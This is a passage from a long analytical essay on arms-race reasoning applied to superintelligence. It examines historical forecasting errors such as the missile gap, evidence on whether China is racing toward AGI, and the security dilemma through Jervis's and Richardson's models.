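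Premise 1 was therefore close to false for Germany. It was true for Japan whatever the Allies did, because Ishii started years before them. The Allied weapons did not stop Japan from attacking Chinese cities, and Britain had designed its cattle cakes for German farms, so it is hard to defend the Allied programmes as a lucky precaution against Japan's. A correct forecast about Japan would have supported different measures, such as investigating the Chinese reports properly and helping China to control plague.

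### Why the estimates ran high

Secrecy caused the first part of the error. American analysts could track Soviet missile tests but could not see factories or most launch sites. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described the problem in a February 1961 briefing note reproduced in the CIA history. He was confident that the agencies had detected virtually all successful firings, but he called the evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were producing and deploying "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he gave them because the threat was too important for the government to plan without any.

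The missile analysts had to give a number without firm evidence of deployment, and their rule was that a lack of evidence did not mean a lack of deployment. This is reasonable when most of a country is out of view. But if finding nothing never lowers the estimate, only discoveries can change it, and they mostly raise it. The first official estimate to mention a Soviet nuclear aircraft, in November 1957, followed the same rule. The estimate stated that there was no positive evidence of such research and that the Soviets were probably doing it.

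Planning for the worst case then raises the figure further. It makes sense for a defence planner to prepare for more missiles than the analysts expect, because having too few defences could be disastrous and having too many is merely expensive. But if people pass on the planning figure as if it were the forecast, the next office adds its own margin to it. If three offices in turn each add 50 per cent for safety, the final figure is 3.4 times the original. People can also inflate an estimate by reporting what a rival could build as what it will build. The December 1957 figure of 500 missiles was for what the Soviets could have, and the analysts did not publish a figure for the probable build-up until February 1960, but people who feared a gap had little reason to distinguish between the two.

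To predict what a rival will do from what it could do, analysts must make assumptions about what it wants, and they tend to assume that it thinks as they do. The Americans cared intensely about the vulnerability of their own bombers, so they worked out how many missiles it would take to destroy them and concluded that the Soviets would want about that many as soon as possible. They also knew that the Soviets had cut back their long-range bomber force, which earlier American estimates had greatly exaggerated. They presumed that the money was going into missiles, and so treated evidence that the Soviets were not racing to build one weapon as a reason to expect them to race to build another. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, and they estimated Soviet ICBM numbers more accurately, although they did poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the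 period.

Rivals also exaggerate. A weak state gains by looking strong, so its boasts are poor evidence of what it has. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which for ICBMs was a lie. In November 1961, after the Soviets gave up on their nuclear aircraft, the defence minister and the head of military intelligence proposed spreading a false story that it had flown successfully. Garthoff found no sign that anyone did so.

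Finally, some of the people supplying the estimates benefit if the threat is large. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that great powers often expand or arm beyond what is good for them because the groups that profit, such as armed services and arms manufacturers, are small and well organised, while the burden is spread thinly over everybody else. These groups also control much of the expert information. They trade support with one another, which leaves the country with more commitments than any one group wanted, and they justify the result with exaggerated claims about national security. Leaders who repeat these claims for long enough may come to believe them.

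The nuclear aircraft fits this account well. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission were jointly paying for the American aircraft, and their members on the committee that assessed Soviet atomic work were its most consistent alarmists. Between 1958 and 1961, Air Force intelligence dissented from eight of the eleven estimates that dealt with the subject, each time suggesting faster Soviet progress. Garthoff observes that the estimates of the Soviet programme followed the decline of the American one more closely than they followed what little was known about Soviet work. When Kennedy cancelled the American project, several manufacturers protested loudly, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*.

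Self-interest explains less of the missile gap. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM force, gave the highest forecast, 200. But the CIA, which had no missile programme to fund, still forecast 150, at least six times the revised figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, forecast at least double that figure. Most of the error was therefore common to all the forecasters, and probably came from the missing evidence and the assumptions they used to replace it. Snyder also found that advocates of expansion often portray the enemy as a paper tiger that will collapse if confronted, so his theory does not predict that threats will always be made to look as large as possible. Advocates can sell a programme more easily if the rival seems dangerous but beatable.

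### When the rival was ahead of the forecast

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, American intelligence had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable one. General Groves had expected the Soviets to take perhaps twenty years. He wrongly thought they were short of good uranium ore, and he underrated their industry. Soviet spies had also supplied detailed information about the American design. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the Manhattan Project from Washington, made a much better estimate in September 1944, when they warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years.

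Soviet secrecy kept Americans from knowing that the Soviets had a bomb, and later that they lacked missiles. When forecasters know little about a rival, they can overestimate or underestimate it by more, and their assumptions determine which. Many Americans assumed after the war that the Soviets were technically backward, then assumed the opposite after Sputnik.

Underestimating a rival can also do harm. The 1949 Soviet test came as a shock, and within five months President Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. If the government had believed Bush and Conant, it would have had several years to plan for the end of its monopoly. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western governments also underestimated the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

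### What a few cases can show

These examples are famous largely because somebody was badly wrong. They don't show how often such forecasts fail, since people rarely write cautionary histories about estimates that were roughly right. Belfield acknowledges this, citing the American forecast of the Soviet bomb as an error in the other direction and the battleship race of the early 1900s as a case where governments may have judged their rivals correctly. When a reader objected that he had drawn lessons from two convenient cases, he replied that he meant the German bomb and the missile gap as cautionary tales and was not claiming that mistaken races are typical.

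Finding out which error is more common requires comparing all the forecasts of a given type with what happened. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter did this in 1974 for the Pentagon's yearly forecasts of Soviet missile numbers and found that they had been too low through most of the 1960s. The Americans overestimated the Soviet ICBM force until 1961 and then underestimated it for years, so it is hard to argue that governments always exaggerate their rivals' strength.

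The cases show that well-informed people with access to secret intelligence can be wrong about a rival by a factor of ten, and can stay wrong for four years. A builder should therefore be slow to set q, the chance that the rival will build, at 0.9 merely because officials sound sure. The missile gap and the nuclear aircraft also show that a high q can be correct and still mislead. The Soviets were in fact working on both long-range missiles and a nuclear aircraft. But the case for a crash programme depended on how many missiles they would have and how soon the aircraft would fly, and the Americans had almost no evidence on either point.

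## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

When people use the argument about AI, the rival they name most often is China. The usual claim is that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, which combines four questions:

- Does China want advanced AI for its economy?
- Do Chinese companies aim at AGI?
- Has the Chinese government made superintelligence a national goal?
- Could China get there first, or soon after the United States?

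China clearly wants AI for its economy, and at least some of its companies aim to build AGI, but its government has shown no public sign of making superintelligence a national goal. As long as China is short of advanced chips, it is unlikely to build superintelligence first, though it could well be only months behind. People can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about whether China is racing, because those who say it is often mean its companies and those who deny it often mean its government.

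### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017 China's State Council, or cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to that plan. China's main AI strategy today, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the country's industries, boost growth and ease its demographic problems. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the strategy. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

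China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to the trade-press report *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.) Spending on this scale is good evidence that China wants AI, but we can't infer much from it about China's purpose, because running AI in factories and offices also takes a lot of computing power.

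Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argues that China is not racing. His chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) compares the rhetoric of the race with what China says and does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he says that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the race story is in the West. He thinks the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

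In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate for reaching it. They added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a major investment like the Manhattan Project. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state project.

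Rendall and colleagues came to a similar view in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and do not find China "obviously talking or behaving" as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add "at any rate in public", which matters because a state can hide a programme, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons.

There is also some evidence that Chinese policy is changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful tool more than a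 machine that outperforms people. Even so, the national plan now includes AGI, which the AI+ Initiative did not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for security reasons. This is much less strict than nuclear secrecy, but it suggests that officials think these people know things worth protecting.

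### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence about a Chinese company's aims is a leaked transcript of a meeting in May 2026, at which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, spoke to investors for almost four hours. The transcript began to circulate in July. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026) publishes a version of it, but warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text, and that names and figures may be wrong because speech-recognition software produced it. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is largely genuine.

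Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and that its commercial products are by-products. He expects AI first to learn continuously, then to help develop its successors, and then to move into robots. Rendall and colleagues describe the second step, AI improving AI, as a possible fast route to superintelligence.

It is less clear that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is racing. According to the extracts in 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), his staff seldom work overtime and choose for themselves what to do with about half their time. He also said that DeepSeek would release even its strongest models for anyone to download, which would be an odd plan if he expected the first owner of AGI to dominate everyone else. But 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports that he wants to cut the American lead to six months or even three, and he ranked timing second only to cost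 among the things that decide who wins.

The heads of Zhipu AI and Alibaba have also said that they want to build AGI. Their companies have spent modestly by American standards. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. More money is now arriving, and Cunningham reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round. Chinese scientists disagree about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world.

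These ambitions weaken the case that Ó hÉigeartaigh and others make, at least as a reply to premise 1. By his own account, American companies are racing to AGI, and they started without a government Manhattan Project. Chinese companies could also reach AGI without a national goal. The lack of a state project does show that China has not yet put its full resources behind the attempt, which affects how soon it might succeed.

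### Who says there is a race

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation is evidence of what an American commission wanted the United States to do, though people often cite it as a sign that the race is on. A Chinese official could reasonably cite it as proof that the Americans were racing.

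The article in Transformer draws on *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper finds that technology companies have used the race to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

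This fits Snyder's account of small, well-informed groups that profit from exaggerated threats. But people with a motive to exaggerate can still be partly right, as they were about the Soviet nuclear aircraft. The companies' interests are a reason to discount their testimony about China and look for other evidence.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues both that the competition with China is not a race and that it is not worth running. The second claim depends on premises 3 and 4, and someone who thinks China is racing hard could still accept it.

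### How far behind China is

The largest AI data centres in China are much smaller than the largest in the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

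Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, so the site has the equivalent of roughly 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger by early 2028.

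China's main constraint is chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China has plenty of electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes as a possible way to narrow the gap, but electricity can only partly make up for a lack of chips.

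Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. They will have the equivalent of about a million H100s this way in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relies on a South China Morning Post report. A million H100s is more than twelve times Horinger's capacity and nearly equal to Colossus 2's, so the 7 per cent figure understates what Chinese developers can use.

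The forecast for 2027 may already be out of date. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that in November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). But if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China's computing power therefore depends a good deal on what the United States allows.

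The gap between the models is smaller than the gap in computing power, though estimates of it differ. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. Liang put it at 12 to 18 months. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives an overall performance gap of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models. A small difference in test scores can represent many months of work, and comparisons of released models exclude any models that companies keep private.

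China can also train large models without Nvidia. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible, though the model is weaker than the best American ones. He estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of China's best. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory do it in about five days. Developing such a model also takes many experiments, and the main run may account for a fifth or less of the total computing.

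A Chinese company would therefore need an unexpected discovery, or an American pause, to reach superintelligence first in the next few years. It is much more plausible that one would get there soon afterwards. An article from the Lowy Institute argues that Chinese laboratories are probably well placed to follow closely if American ones succeed, and that the United States might be no better at keeping a monopoly than it was with the atomic bomb.

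### Why capability and intent need separate evidence

It is easy to repeat the missile-gap mistake with data centres by assuming that a rival will build what it could build. A satellite image can show how much heat a data centre gives off, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Liang's remarks, by contrast, are good evidence of what he wants but poor evidence that he can get it.

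Premise 1 requires that somebody in China make a serious attempt to build superintelligence and succeed. The chance q that China builds it if the Americans abstain is therefore the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the chance of an attempt is 0.9 and the chance of success is 0.5, q is 0.45. Even if both are 0.85, q is only about 0.72, which is below the break-even value of 0.77 in the earlier illustrative calculation. Someone who treats strong evidence of China's ambition as if it settled the question will set q too high.

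China's chance of building superintelligence alone also depends on the period considered. It might be very low over three years and very high over thirty. A high chance over thirty years would be a reason for an American research programme, but not for rushing. Estimates of how close China is now do not directly show how long it would take alone, because Chinese developers have had American models to learn from and would have fewer if the Americans stopped.

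The Chinese government could adopt superintelligence as a goal at a single meeting, so nobody should treat its present lack of interest as permanent. But it would then need years to make the chips and build the data centres. The shortage of chips therefore gives the United States some warning, provided that it keeps watching and does not sell China the missing chips.

### How China read the American debate of September 2026

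Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views after Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported Chinese experts' reaction for the state-run newspaper Global Times. The experts thought the two American camps shared the goal of holding China back.

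They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei had also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that people who are struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, accused the Americans of assuming that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". A Foreign Ministry spokesman was milder. He called for open and inclusive development and warned that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

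These comments are weak evidence of Chinese plans. A state newspaper selected them, and the experts it quoted work on telecoms and trade. None is quoted as saying that China should build superintelligence first. The comments are better evidence of how an American slowdown looks from China. Ma's prediction is premise 1 applied to the United States, and a Chinese official who believed it would have the same reason to keep building as an American who believed Johnson. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, since each country may keep building because it expects the other to.

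### What would settle the four questions

Hardly anyone disputes that China wants AI for its economy. Only something like China abandoning its AI+ Initiative would cast doubt on this.

The best test of whether a company is serious about AGI is whether it keeps a large share of its scarce chips for research and for training bigger models, even when it could earn more by serving customers. If DeepSeek stopped releasing its strongest models, that would suggest it had either changed its business plan or decided a lead was worth protecting. Leaked speeches are weaker evidence than chip use or release decisions, because founders have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors.

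A national goal of superintelligence would probably leave traces even if the government did not announce it. The government might set a date and a budget, take chips from competing companies for one project, or stop leading researchers from publishing. Open publication in German physics journals was a similar clue during the war. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American intelligence track Chinese data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling, and key organisations and researchers. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress before. If several years of such monitoring found no central project, the claim that the Chinese state is racing would be hard to defend.

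Whether China could be first, or close behind, depends mainly on its chips. A rapid rise in its production of fast memory would be a useful sign, as would a Chinese model that equalled the best American one after training entirely on Chinese hardware. The restrictions of November 2026 will also provide a test, if they hold. If the American lead then grows from nine months to two years, that would mean Chinese companies had been keeping up largely with the help of American chips and models. If the lead stays at nine months, they can follow closely without that help.

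## Whether building first provokes the rival

China has shown no public sign of making superintelligence a national goal, but an American crash programme might give it a reason to do so. Premise 2 assumes that there are no such effects. In the earlier calculation, provoking the rival adds (r − q)d to the expected harm, where q is the rival's chance of building if we abstain, r is its chance of building if we build, and d is the harm if both have the technology.

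### The security dilemma

Two states can provoke each other even if both want only to be safe. The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them fear attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more to fear.

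The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a similar idea at about the same time. As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, he thought the trouble arose because people who know their own intentions are peaceful can't see how anyone could find them threatening. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming this mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed. A builder can reassure its rival while it builds only if Herz was right.

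Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. A government has to judge whether another state's weapons are for attack or protection, and then choose whether to deter or reassure that state. Wrongly suspecting a peaceful neighbour can create hostility that neither wanted, while wrongly trusting an aggressor leaves the government open to coercion. Once a government has concluded that the other state is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler no longer call its position a security dilemma.

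In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives the example of the naval rivalry before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany's navy was a weapon against Britain, but says the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

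Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memo with much the same reasoning as the "someone else will build it" argument. It concerned a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author reasoned that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one, and that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. He therefore favoured building, without considering what would happen if neither country did.

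### Jervis's two conditions

According to Jervis, how much one state's defences alarm another depends on whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defensive weapons are recognisable, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. By one test, defence has the advantage if a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of its own.

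| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side is tempted to strike first | The dilemma remains, but both sides can often be secure |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression may succeed | Both sides are secure, and an aggressor reveals itself by what it builds |

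Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the top right cell of the table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the belief had already contributed to the arms races and the rush to mobilise.

If two states deter each other by threatening each other's cities with nuclear weapons, a state that learns to shoot down missiles could attack without fearing retaliation, so its defenses look like preparation for war. Missiles on submarines, by contrast, are poor weapons for destroying the other side's submarines. Jervis argues that each side can therefore build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond, provided that both care only about being able to retaliate. So whether premise 2 holds can depend on the weapon, even between the same two rivals.

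### Richardson's model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the pair of equations that came out of this work:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
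- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a country's existing arms place on further growth, mainly through their cost.
- g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. Negative values represent good will, as Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, explain.

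Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations gives

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

If both grievances are positive, these levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. Fatigue then outweighs the reactions, and both countries move towards these levels however many arms they start with. If kl is greater than ab, the reactions outweigh fatigue and arms grow without limit.

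Suppose a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.5, each country settles at 15/0.75 = 20. Each would have settled at 10 if the other had stayed unarmed, so half of each arsenal is a response to the other. If k = l = 1.2, the formula gives −50. A country can't have a negative quantity of weapons, so there is no level at which the two settle. When both countries have the same level of arms z, each one's arms grow at a rate of 10 + 0.2z, which increases as z does.

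The equations also show that a country that assumes its rival will stand still underestimates how much it will build and overestimates its lead. Both countries start at 20, with k = l = 0.5, and the first launches a new programme that raises its g from 10 to 16. If the second country stayed at 20, the first would settle at 26, a lead of 6. But the second country reacts, and they settle at 28 and 24, a lead of only 4.

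Jervis reaches a similar result without equations. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did, so each reply is smaller than the last and the arms race dies out. This corresponds to k and l below 1 when a and b equal 1.

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the spending's exponential growth as support. Smith points out that the same growth could come from pressures inside each country, such as arms makers seeking orders, or from both countries reacting to a third. Later researchers estimated the model's equations for many pairs of countries and found limited evidence of stable reactions. The equations fitted India and Pakistan fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down after that, around the time both went nuclear.

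The model is therefore more useful for organising the question than for forecasting. Richardson said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations also describe how much each country builds, whereas premise 2 is about whether a rival starts building at all.

### Stalin's order of August 1945

In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. His letter may have made little difference, since spies had already reported the British research. The Soviet Union began a small atomic project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1943.

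Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project few resources until the Americans used the bomb. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed an order putting the project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, with very wide powers to obtain people and materials. The historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions minister that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance, and asked them for a bomb as quickly as possible.

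This is good evidence that the American bomb made the Soviets build faster. It is weaker evidence that they would never have built one otherwise, because their scientists understood fission and had already started work. Some of the shock came from seeing two cities destroyed, so an unused American bomb might have provoked less of a response. The Americans had begun their programme out of fear of Germany, but the Soviet Union, which they had hardly considered in 1939, was the state that responded. A builder who considers only how the feared rival will react can miss the reactions of other states.

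### Would the Soviets have answered restraint on the hydrogen bomb?

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The eight members who met that October all advised against it.

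Six of them saw a chance to set some limits on war by example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge. The majority did not rely on the Soviets following the American example. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from developing one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

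The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be if restraint failed. Jervis writes that opponents of the crash programme thought America's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Holloway describes a group under Yakov Zeldovich that studied it in the late 1940s and a second group, under Igor Tamm, that joined the work in 1948. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, thought of a workable design that autumn, a year before the American committee met, and the Soviets tested a bomb based on it in August 1953. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Beria, and that they would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness.

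Other testimony supports the same conclusion. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) cites a private remark in 1946 by the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov, who told an American reporter that the Soviets would meet Western concessions with further demands. But Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and did not know what Stalin was thinking, and Litvinov was speaking about diplomacy in general. Jervis warns that behaviour alone seldom reveals whether a state is acting from fear or ambition, since both can lead to the same hostile acts.

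President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that American work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. About four weeks later, the Soviet government formally ordered its scientists to develop one. The timing suggests that Truman's decision sped up the Soviet program, although the successful Soviet atomic test of 1949 had also freed people to work on it.

The American decision therefore probably changed the pace of Soviet work more than its direction. Because q was already high, the advocates of the hydrogen bomb had a better case on the first half of premise 2 than the builders of the atomic bomb. They may still have been wrong to hurry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited and still responded in time if the Soviets had gone ahead.

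### Did Soviet missiles follow American ones?

Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, gave the best-known official account of mutual provocation in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that a nuclear build-up by either side necessarily triggers a reaction from the other, and called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". His main example was his own department's build-up. In 1961 the Soviets had few long-range missiles but could have built many, so the United States built a large force as insurance. McNamara said that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had had better information, and that the Soviet build-up under way in 1967 was partly a response.

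He used the same reasoning against a heavy missile defence, predicting that the Soviets would add enough missiles to cancel it out. In the same speech, however, he announced a lighter system to defend against China, even though the Soviets could regard it as the beginning of a larger one.

Albert Wohlstetter replied in two articles in Foreign Policy in 1974. If the Americans had been racing because they exaggerated the Soviet threat, their forecasts should have been too high and their spending should have climbed. But the forecasts had mostly been too low, and Wohlstetter found that American spending on strategic forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen substantially. Harold Brown, then defense secretary, put the objection more bluntly to Congress in 1979: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build."

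The missile counts partly support Brown. The United States stopped adding land-based long-range missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054, while the Soviets continued until they had about 1,600 in the mid-1970s. In Richardson's terms, Brown was saying that l, the Soviet reaction to American arms, was close to zero, and that the Soviets were building for their own reasons.

But a country that is reacting to its rival can keep building while the rival cuts, if it is behind. With the earlier values, a country facing 20 units of arms aims for 20 itself. If it has only 5 when its rival cuts to 18, its target falls to 19, and it still has 14 to add. Missiles also take years to build, so some of the Soviet missiles that appeared in the late 1960s were probably a response to the American expansion at the start of the decade. Catching up explains the Soviet build-up less well after the Soviets passed the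 American total, when internal pressures or a wish for superiority are more likely explanations.

McNamara's "necessarily" was therefore too strong, and Brown's slogan was too simple. Wohlstetter's figures show that the two countries did not match each other year by year, but not that the Soviets would have built the same force if the Americans had never built theirs.

### Could calls for an AGI race start one?

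AI closely fits Jervis's most dangerous case. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them, and a rival can't tell from outside which use its owner intends. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Some analysts they cite fear that it will favour attackers, for example by helping to design biological weapons or find missile submarines. Others expect countermeasures to reduce such advantages. Governments may react to the fear before anyone knows who is right, much as they did before 1914.

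Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when a state races to AGI, its opponents become substantially more likely to race too. The opponents may conclude that they must race to avoid domination and that offering mutual restraint is pointless. Writing in 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no AGI race had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. They warn that a policy of racing could therefore become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

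A public call for a national AGI project could provoke a rival years before the project produced anything. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and most of the Soviet response came after the bomb existed. In 2024, a US commission called for an AGI version in a published report. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a state determined to win would be unlikely to do. Chinese officials therefore have conflicting evidence about American intentions, and the security dilemma gives them a reason to act on the most threatening evidence.

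The best reply is that commercial competition drives both countries anyway. Before the commission wrote its report, American companies were already competing to build AGI, and DeepSeek, founded in 2023, had the same aim. These companies want customers, investment and scientific prestige, so they would probably continue even if both governments stopped talking about a race. In Richardson's terms, g and h are large. If q is already 0.9, r can be at most 0.1 higher, so provocation can add little.

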